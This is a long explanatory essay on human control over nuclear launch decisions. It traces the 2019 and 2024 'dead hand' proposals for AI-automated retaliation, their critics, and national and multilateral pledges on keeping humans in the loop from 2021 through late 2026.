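American policy had reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president since 1948. This excluded generals and ministers, but a president could still choose a response in advance and leave software to judge when to carry it out. Two American specialists proposed something very similar in 2019. In March 2021, a government commission asked the United States to promise that only human beings would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

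### A "dead hand" for the United States

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that American leaders had less and less time to respond to a nuclear attack. Russia and China were developing hypersonic missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more, and cruise missiles that are hard to detect by radar. A president might have six minutes at most to decide, or an attack might cripple the command system before it could respond. Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, pick a response from the approved options and direct the forces to carry it out.

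They expected comparisons with the machines in films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *The Terminator*. They also wrote that their system would differ significantly from the Soviet Perimeter, because it would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that the system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. That is a serious weakness, because Perimeter's best protection against a false alarm was the requirement that it detect explosions on Soviet soil. Without that requirement, the American system would amount to launch on warning without an officer to question whether the warning was real.

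Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They also discussed building forces that could better survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, and placing missiles close to Russia and China to push them to negotiate. They wrote that, whichever solution the country chose, their main concern was the shrinking time to decide.

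Critics replied within weeks. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that no country had ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers would have to train the warning software entirely on simulated attacks. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Field describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards reported other evidence that did not exist. Automation bias counts against full automation, but it also makes a human who merely approves the machine's conclusion a weaker safeguard.

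Horowitz doubted that the United States would build the system, because it could always retaliate after an attack and did not need to match an enemy's speed. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a country can retaliate only after it has been attacked. This is true, but a faster launch would not stop warheads already in flight. It would mainly save American missiles from destruction in their silos, and perhaps deter an enemy who hoped to destroy them.

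O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the threat had changed little. Over a long distance, Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could threaten Washington, but that had been true for decades.

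O'Brien's second objection was that the system would have to work with missing and false data. An enemy would try to deceive American sensors before a war, then attack the sensors and communication lines once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, and O'Brien answered that a Go player can always see where every stone is. People would struggle with bad data too, but he saw no sign that a computer would do better.

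O'Brien did want AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software might have connected them while American commanders were still planning an invasion. To prepare for an attack that might kill the president, O'Brien preferred older solutions such as mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft, or a British-style letter of last resort on each submarine.

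Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also rejected the proposal. He told a conference in September 2019 that he had read the article, and his answer was "No. We do not," according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Although he was otherwise among the strongest supporters of AI, he called nuclear command and control the one area where he hesitated to add it.

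In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) later gave a more detailed design. After taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy so. The system would then match an incoming attack to the nearest scenario and itself authorise the response the president had chosen.

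Lowther and McGiffin maintain that this system gives AI no authority to decide. They have a point about the response, which a president would have chosen in advance, perhaps more carefully than anyone could in six minutes. But the system would decide whether an attack was under way, the step at which the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 arose. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not. Agreement would be weak evidence if the algorithms had learned from the same simulated attacks or received data from the same faulty source, as the American command posts did in June 1980.

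### What the commission asked for

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, released its final report on 1 March 2021, according to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. The commission favoured military AI and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but made an exception for nuclear use. The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended that the United States publicly state that "decisions to authorize nuclear weapons employment must only be made by humans". The commission wanted the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public document on nuclear policy, and wanted similar promises from Russia and China.

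The commission presented its recommended statement as existing policy, citing a Pentagon handbook under which nuclear use "requires the explicit authorization of the President". But Lowther and McGiffin could argue that a president who selects responses and switches on the system has explicitly authorised those responses. The recommended statement therefore went further than the handbook, because it specifically ruled out a decision by machine.

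The commission hoped to reduce other countries' fear of a sudden American strike launched by AI and to encourage them to make the same promise. It conceded that nobody could verify such promises but argued that they could still help in "a classic prisoner's dilemma". A country confident that its rivals were not building dangerous automated systems would have less reason to build its own.

This reasoning does not quite fit a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building the system whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise should change nothing. The commission described a situation in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. Promises can help there, because each side mainly needs reassurance. But a rival's automation may not be the main reason to automate. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared an attack on its leaders,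 and an American promise about software would not have removed that fear.

In a footnote, the commission added that some leaders might hand launch authority to machines because they trust them more than their own officers, and that a political agreement was unlikely to change these leaders' minds. The commission also accepted AI elsewhere in the nuclear system. It wrote that AI "should assist" in early warning and in combining data from several sensors, which might expose false alarms.

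Arms control experts had urged the commission to go further than a promise. They wanted automated "tripwires" in command systems to block any escalation that a person had not approved, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Tripwires would physically restrain the system instead of relying on a government to keep its word.

### Three promises in 2022

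Britain made the first of the 2022 pledges in its defence AI strategy, published on 15 June. The UK government promised that, however it used AI in strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It strongly encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. The 2021 Integrated Review had already promised political control "at all times", and the strategy added only the word "human".

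The British government did not promise to keep AI out of its nuclear forces. In the same passage, it warned that AI might cause escalation at machine speed, but said it might also reduce the risk of miscalculation through better modelling and better-informed decisions. A later UK Defence Journal headline, *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, was stronger than the answer below it, in which the minister, Lord Coaker, repeated the 2022 formula almost word for word.

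France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the second pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated 29 July and submitted to the NPT Review Conference that opened on 1 August. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. They did not mention AI in the paper, which arguably makes the promise broader, because it also applies to a simple automatic trigger with no AI in it.

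In another paragraph of the paper, they promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The two promises belong together because, as Clifford Johnson argued in the 1980s, a president who must approve a computer's conclusion within three minutes is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

The third pledge came in October, in the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, for every action critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The commission had asked for a statement about the decision to authorise use. The pledge also covers the information used to make that decision, its execution, and the decision to stop.

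The promise comes at the end of a passage on the risk of unintended escalation. The Pentagon said there that it could launch its forces during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because enough of them would survive a first strike. It expected to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. If that is right, the United States would seldom face the shortage of time that Lowther and McGiffin's system is meant to address.

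In 2019, Breaking Defense had reported that the Pentagon's standard term for AI in weapons had become "human on the loop", because some tasks, such as cyber defence, moved too fast to wait for a person. The Pentagon promised that it would still wait for a person to decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

### Who may write the list of strike options

The difference between the three promises is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that during a crisis a program analyzes the latest intelligence on an enemy's forces and lists five possible strikes, ranked by expected casualties. The president or prime minister picks the second.

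The British wording permits this, because a politician has chosen the strike and controls the weapons, and the promise does not cover how the options were produced. The commission's proposed wording would also permit it.

Under the joint paper, people must control and be involved in drafting a list of strike options, because the list is surely critical to informing the decision. The better reading requires somebody to control the list before it reaches the leader. If the leader's own involvement were enough, as a government might argue, the word "informing" would add nothing to a promise about the decision itself. Whoever controls the list could still let software write the first draft.

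The American review has a similar effect. The Pentagon defined "in the loop" for weapons that select targets, and the definition is awkward to apply to a program that writes text. The natural equivalent is to require an officer to approve the list before the president sees it.

All three wordings permit an AI-written list, and two of them require a check, though it could be minimal. An officer with two minutes might confirm that the five options are feasible and send them on without knowing what the program left out, such as a sixth option to wait. "Control" arguably requires more of her than approval does, since someone who only forwards a list hardly controls its content, but neither text specifies how much she must understand.

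| Use of software | Commission's proposal, 2021 | British strategy | Joint paper | US posture review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data into a warning | Allowed and encouraged | Allowed | Allowed if people control the critical steps | Allowed if a person approves the critical steps |
| Writing the options from which the leader picks | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people control the drafting | Allowed if a person approves the list |
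| Launching a response the leader chose in advance | Meant to be excluded, but open to argument | Open to argument | Excluded | Excluded |

The last row describes Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. The joint paper and the American review exclude it because nobody would take part in judging the attack or carrying out the response. A defender of this mode could say that it meets the British formula because politicians kept control by choosing the response and holding the switch. That argument weakens once an attack has killed the politicians or cut them off, since the British promise covers "all times".

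The British wording is stronger in other respects. It refers to control of the weapons, so it applies even in peacetime, when nobody is deciding whether to use them. The word "political" also rules out control by generals, whereas under the joint paper the human in control could be a colonel.

### A clause that cost signatures

On 16 February 2023, the United States tried to extend the three allies' promise to other countries. At a conference on military AI in The Hague, the State Department presented a political declaration, not legally binding, for them to join. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted the declaration's nuclear clause, which repeated the joint paper's language on human control but replaced "we will" with "States should".

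DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* wrongly described the clause as barring AI from any involvement in nuclear use. The clause required people to take part in the critical actions but did not exclude AI from them.

No other country publicly signed the February version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security. When the United States relaunched the declaration that November, it left out the nuclear clause. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the ten remaining measures, none of which mentions nuclear weapons. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the declaration. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and 58 a year later.

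Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, gave the official explanation for the omission at the launch on 13 November. According to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), she said consultations with allies had suggested that AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion". The full version of the CNAS commentary, in Lawfare, attributes the omission to the hesitancy of many states without nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the worry about legitimacy that some of their officials had raised.

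Dropping the clause probably helped win the signatures, but the United States also changed other parts of the text and had nine more months to persuade people. The omission made little difference to American policy, because the posture review still contained the promise.

Endorsing the declaration does not commit a state to having a person decide on nuclear use, but the declaration may still affect nuclear forces indirectly. Its measures apply to all military AI, including software that advises commanders, with no exception for nuclear systems. States that endorsed it should train users to resist automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

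### A bill in Congress

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who had sponsored the bill against presidential first strikes, also tried to exclude machines from the launch decision by law. In April 2023 they introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act with two other members of the House, Don Beyer and Ken Buck. The bill would have forbidden the government to spend money on using an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for one.

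If passed, the bill would have been harder to undo than the posture review. Because it covered the selection of targets, it would also have applied to part of the work of writing strike options, but it did not cover warning software. The bill did not pass, and Congress later adopted only the milder policy statement in the defence act for 2025.

### The appeal to China and Russia

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to pledge, as the United States, Britain and France had, to keep nuclear weapons under human control. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*, which drew on a Reuters report. He wanted all five permanent members of the UN Security Council to treat human control as a norm of responsible behaviour.

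The timing was favourable in one respect, because a week earlier the United States and China had agreed in Beijing to hold their first official talks on AI. But China had other priorities in nuclear diplomacy, and in February had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty against using nuclear weapons first, a commitment the United States was unwilling to make. The White House later said that China had refused to commit to human control, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Experts told the outlet that China had indicated at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided a direct official statement about nuclear decisions.

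### The Seoul blueprint

A two-day summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain ended on 10 September 2024 with a Blueprint for Action, which called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Apart from that phrase, the nuclear clause used the language of the 2022 joint paper. Nearly 100 countries took part, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. South Korea hosted the summit with Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya.

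More than 60 countries eventually endorsed the blueprint. Su and colleagues list four with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Of these, only Pakistan had not made the pledge before, so its endorsement was the summit's main gain for the pledge. The many endorsements from states without nuclear weapons suggest that the objections of 2023 had weakened, or that these states minded the clause less when the United States was not the document's only author.

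The wording had softened by the time of the Seoul text. In 2022 three governments wrote that they "will" keep human control, and in February 2023 the United States proposed that states "should" do so. The Seoul text recognises that human control is crucial but does not specify what any state will do. It also has no legal force, so Pakistan's endorsement is better evidence of its diplomatic position than of how it would run its nuclear forces in a war.

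Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. China attended but did not endorse the blueprint. It had joined a more general call to action at The Hague in 2023, which had no nuclear clause. China may have objected more to the broad wording on "informing and executing" than to the principle, since Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed two months later to a narrower statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

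## 2024 to 2026: which states joined the pledge

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, this was the two countries' first agreement on the issue. Over the next two years, Russia and India made their own statements, and the United Nations General Assembly asked for firmer statements.

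States have no common text to sign. Each government chose its own wording and type of document, so two states that both favour human control may have promised quite different things.

### The sentence from Lima

Each government published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, but Biden and Xi did not sign anything. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, attributes the same sentence on nuclear weapons to both readouts. He also quotes a second sentence, on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Officials had probably negotiated the shared wording, since governments often describe the same meeting quite differently, as these two did after Shenzhen in 2026.

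The sentence commits China and the United States to little. "Affirmed the need" states a principle, whereas the three Western allies had written "we will" in 2022. "Maintain" implies that both countries already have human control, so neither had to change anything. The sentence covers only the decision, so both can still use AI to detect an attack, draft the options and transmit the order. GZERO Media's headline about China rejecting "AI-powered nukes" is therefore too strong.

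The agreement was still a diplomatic gain for the United States, because China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. The narrow wording probably made the agreement possible, since the United States had already promised more in 2022 and China accepted nothing that would affect its warning systems.

### "Positive human actions"

A month later the US Congress put a related principle into law, in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under this section, AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

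A "positive" action here is an affirmative one, such as turning a key or entering a code. Failing to cancel an automatic launch order would not count, so the principle requires a human in the loop, whose action is needed to launch, and not just a human on the loop, who can cancel a launch. The plural "actions" suggests several human steps, as in the present launch procedure, but the section does not specify how many or which ones.

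Congress assumed that the president had made a decision and did not state that a human must make it. Its wording still rules out Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. They could argue that the president had decided by choosing a response in advance, but no person would have acted to carry out that decision. Their argument would work better against a pledge that covers only the decision, like the one from Lima.

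The section does not protect against a false warning. If a president believed a false software warning of incoming missiles and ordered a launch, and the crews then turned their keys, people would have taken every positive action the law requires.

### Nine statements compared

The Arms Control Association collected the wording of the later statements in its July 2026 fact sheet. The table lists them alongside the two American texts of 2024.

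| Statement | Key words | Names the leader? | Subject | Whose conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control" | No | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A shared principle |
| US Congress, December 2024 | "positive human actions" | Yes, the president | Carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Its own country's |
| Russia to the UN, December 2024 | Human control as "an important constraint" | No | Weapons with AI in general | A general position |
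| Pakistan to the UN, probably 2025 | "meaningful human control" | No | Decisions on nuclear use | Urges others |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | "under human control" | No | "All relevant weapons systems" | A general principle |
| India in Geneva, February 2026 | "will remain under human control" | No | Decisions about nuclear weapons | Its own, now and later |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop'" | Yes, the president | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Its own, as a promise |
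| Russian report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "a decisive role" | No, but mentions the top leadership | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Its own, as present practice |
| French report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Recalls the joint paper of 2022 | No | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Its own, as a promise |

Only the United States names its leader in a pledge about machines. For Russia and India, a separate doctrine or press release identifies who decides on nuclear use. No published text clearly identifies who decides in China.

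### Russia and Pakistan write to the United Nations

Russia and Pakistan both made their submissions in response to Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. The Arms Control Association dates the Russian submission to the same month. That would have been a very quick reply, so it may date from early 2025.

Russia wrote about weapons with AI in general and held the human decision-maker responsible for the decision to use force. It listed several ways to exercise human control but objected to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

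The objection is partly fair, because nobody has agreed what makes control meaningful, and a state could sign a treaty containing the phrase and then interpret it as it liked. But the best remedy is to define the term, and Russia's own 2026 formula, that human judgement plays "a decisive role", is no more precise than the ones it rejected.

Pakistan used the phrase that Russia had objected to, noting that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It said it supports this principle and "urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines "nuclear-weapon states" as those that tested a weapon before 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Pakistan is not one of the five and is not a party to the treaty. On a strict reading, it was urging five other governments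 to make a promise that it had not quite made itself. Pakistan probably did not intend to exempt its own forces, since it had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, but its statement did not make this explicit.

### China's white paper

In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China wrote that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The Arms Control Association counts this among China's commitments, although the quoted passage does not mention nuclear weapons. The only Chinese commitment on the association's list that deals specifically with nuclear use is the one Xi agreed with Biden in Lima a year earlier.

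Responsibility is also a weaker idea than control. A ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep, and a commander could bear the ultimate responsibility for a missile that software had launched. Any commitment that a person will make the launch decision therefore rests mainly on the second half of the sentence, about human control.

That half seems aimed at weapons that act without permission from above, a natural worry for a state with such a centralised command. It fits less well when the leadership has deliberately authorised a system to act by itself.

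### India's sentence

India's statement is the shortest. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". By saying "will remain", he both described the present arrangement and promised to keep it. "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" is broader than the Lima wording because it could include decisions to arm or move the weapons as well as to fire them.

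The promise came as India's nuclear forces were changing. For years India was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles. Flatoff and colleagues report an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that India had no warheads regularly deployed on missiles in January 2025 and twelve a year later, some of them on a submarine that goes on patrol. When a warhead is stored separately, software cannot start a nuclear attack by itself, because people must first put the weapon together. Deployed warheads lack that physical barrier, so the promise matters more than it would have in 2024.

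China is changing in the same direction. The institute found that China had begun to keep some silo missiles at higher readiness and might be moving towards launching a counterstrike on early warning. A state that plans to fire within minutes has more reason to automate its reply than one that expects to wait for the first explosion, so the lack of a nuclear promise in China's white paper is a little more troubling.

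However, the promise is weak in form. Misri, a senior civil servant, made it in one line of a speech, and India has not added it to its published doctrine, which dates from 2003.

### Three reports to the Review Conference

The Trump administration's report to the 2026 conference kept the Biden administration's promise of a human in the loop, but shortened it. In 2022, the Pentagon promised this for "all actions critical to" informing and carrying out the president's decisions. In the 2026 report, the Trump administration promises a human in the loop in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions".

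The removal of the words "all actions critical to" can be read as strengthening or weakening the promise. Governments can no longer avoid it by declaring an action uncritical. But the old wording required a person for each critical action, and the new wording may not. For example, software at a warning centre might perform ten steps in a row, with one officer reading the final screen. Under the 2022 wording, the Pentagon would have had to argue that the ten steps were not critical, whereas under the 2026 wording it could answer that the officer was a human in the loop for informing the president.

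The Pentagon's drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation, and the continuity has some significance because a president of the other party could easily have dropped the pledge.

In its report, Russia says it already ensures that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its "highest military and political leadership" (unofficial translation). Kimball also quotes Russia as calling this approach "an immutable constant" in the face of technological progress.

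A decisive role is not necessarily the only one. The report also mentions the military leadership, whereas under the 2024 doctrine the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. These statements may not conflict, since "the field of nuclear weapons" includes storage, maintenance and other work that generals oversee. But because the phrase is so broad, the Russian sentence is not clearly about the decision to use them.

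The claim would also be compatible with Perimeter if officers make the last decision there. If "immutable" also covers the Soviet years, the claim is hard to accept without more evidence, because former Soviet officials disagreed about whether officers made that decision.

France referred to the joint commitment of August 2022 in its report, under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use", but made no new promise. China published its national report in April. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026) quotes the report's call for the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's list cites no pledge from the Chinese report and no British statement after the Seoul summit.

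### What the General Assembly asked for

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. It urges any nuclear-weapon state that has not yet done so to "adopt and publish national policies and doctrines" saying that command systems that integrate AI should remain under "human control and oversight" and should "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not binding, because the Assembly can only recommend such steps.

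It nevertheless sets a higher standard than most of the pledges meet. It covers the whole command system as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. It calls for doctrine, which guides a state's own officers, whereas several governments have offered diplomatic statements. It also calls on states to "operationalize" the principle, that is, turn it into working rules.

The verb "initiate" also makes the resolution stricter than the Lima wording, which requires a human to control the decision but doesn't say that a machine should not begin one. Suppose software detected an attack, recommended a strike unprompted, and started a ten-minute countdown for the president to approve it. The president would still decide, but a machine would have begun the process and set the pace. A government could reply that every warning system starts a decision in some sense, since a satellite alarm has always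 been the reason to wake the leader. The resolution would be clearer if it distinguished an alarm from a recommendation.

How the existing statements measure up depends on how strictly one reads "policies and doctrines".

- The United States comes closest. It had a human-control promise in a published posture review, and Congress had declared a policy in law.
- Britain and France had published policies before the resolution, although the British one covers political control of the weapons and not the steps that inform the decision.
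- Russia has published a description of its practice, but its nuclear doctrine of 2024 only identifies the president as the one who decides.
- China has a joint sentence with a former American president and a general principle in a white paper.
- India has a line in a speech.

Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea could also say that the resolution is not addressed to them, if "nuclear weapon States" has the same meaning as in the treaty. That would be a technical excuse, but it would mean the resolution does not cover North Korea, whose law has an automatic retaliation clause.

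None of these states has publicly explained how it applies the principle. Kimball proposes building on the resolution with regular reports to a standing group of government experts, who could question each state about the AI tools in its command systems. States would probably keep the important details secret, but having to answer questions every year would make it harder for them to leave "human control" undefined. The experts could also compare answers that are now in unrelated documents.

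Other forums have made less progress. A second 2025 resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges on military AI that Kimball calls inconclusive. The summit series that produced the Seoul blueprint continued in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, but he says it lacks American, Russian and Chinese support and that its agenda is too broad to deal properly with nuclear command.

### Why the Review Conference ended without agreement

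About 130 states took part in the NPT Review Conference in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. It was the most obvious place to turn the separate promises into a shared one, because all five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty had by then made some statement on human control. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

Flatoff and colleagues report that the final draft failed because the states could not agree on how to address Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war on Iran. Human control was not the reason. The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward. "No one blocked consensus," he explained, because he had never asked for a decision.

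The negotiations were already going badly for disarmament before that. Kimball writes that the five removed any passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue". The United States had proposed talks among several powers on strategic stability, but China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, replied that China was not interested. After the conference, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking.

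These refusals matter for the pledge because states would need a forum to explain what they mean by human control. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. An agreed conference document might have included a sentence endorsing human control, but without talks it would have remained as vague as the promises states had already made.

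### The lawmakers' letter

Trump and Xi discussed nuclear weapons during a state visit on 14 and 15 May 2026. Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, but that China had made no commitment. He expected to meet Xi three more times before the end of the year.

Before the next meeting, on 15 September, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu wrote that "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself" and urged Trump to get Xi to commit China to that principle, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). They did not accuse China of authorising AI to launch anything.

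Xi had already affirmed something similar with Biden in Lima. But Biden had left office, and an understanding recorded in two readouts depends heavily on the leaders who reached it. The request in the letter was also slightly broader than what Xi had affirmed. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while a rule against AI launching one by itself would extend to the steps that carry out the decision.

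Markey and Lieu wrote that the United States "already requires" human involvement, citing Section 1638, which Lieu's office credits to them. This overstates the law, which sets out a policy but prohibits nothing. A Chinese negotiator might fairly have asked whether it had required any change to American systems.

### The Washington summit

Xi spent three days in Washington later that month. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on AI, which it now called "super intelligence" or SI, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides were to hold talks by November. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

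China's foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and prevent the misuse of AI. None of these accounts includes the promise on nuclear launch that the lawmakers had requested.

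The two channels could still help in a crisis. If an American warning system reported Chinese missiles, a call to Beijing might produce independent evidence that the alarm was false, provided that someone answered within a few minutes and the Americans believed the answer. A pledge alone does not give the person in the loop such evidence.

On 23 October Wang raised the subject again, telling two American visitors that the United States and China had a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI "remains under human control and benefits the people", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general, which would presumably include AI in a missile force, but he did not specify which actions a person there must approve.

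### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement. It includes Trump's remarks on relations with China and on Taiwan, but none on AI.

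Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way summit on the same day. Xinhua's full text of the declaration, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or human control.

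The American account of an agreement on military AI comes from a television interview that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave the next day. He described the agreement in three ways, in remarks that AsiaOne quoted from a Reuters report. He said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

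| Text | Nuclear weapons | AI | What it requires of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts from Lima, 2024 | Named | Named | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Chinese account from Shenzhen, 2026 | Not named | Named | Control over AI in general |
| Three-way declaration, 2026 | Named | Not named | Nothing |
| Bessent's account, 2026 | Not named in the quoted remarks | Named | Involvement in major military action |

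In 2024 the two governments published the same sentence connecting human control with nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen the two subjects appeared in separate texts. The three-way declaration could easily have joined them again, because it already dealt with nuclear risk, and Russia, China and the United States had all made public statements on human control. The leaders may have left human control out because the text was short and mostly symbolic, or because nobody proposed including it.

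Bessent's three versions mean different things. In the first, a machine makes the decision and a person is merely "involved", which might mean only that an officer receives a notice. The third is the most useful because a nuclear strike is surely a major military operation, and a rule about launching one would cover both the decision and the steps that carry it out. If Xi accepted that wording, China went further than it had with Biden and gave Markey and Lieu much of what they wanted, but the Chinese account does not confirm that he did.

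Most likely, the two leaders agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge of military AI, and each side then described this in the way it preferred. Xi has reason to favour broad language about AI because it puts no particular pressure on his nuclear forces. Trump's officials wanted results to show from the trip. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) judged in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that it produced few tangible victories.

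### Since the summit

Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that the United States and China could work together on safeguards for super intelligence (SI), according to Shen and Wang. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." The day before, he had rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). An understanding between the two leaders would suit Trump better than a treaty because it needs no inspectors or Senate vote, but either leader could easily abandon it.

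Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on its military use. That is plausible for the decision to fire nuclear weapons, since neither leader gains anything by giving up control, but less so for the earlier work of detecting and assessing an attack, where each side might fear that the other's software will be faster.

The promised nuclear dialogue has no date. Renshaw and Hunnicutt note that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. After the summit, an observer quoted by Shen and Wang still considered three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic. Kimball welcomed the leaders' statement on nuclear war but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

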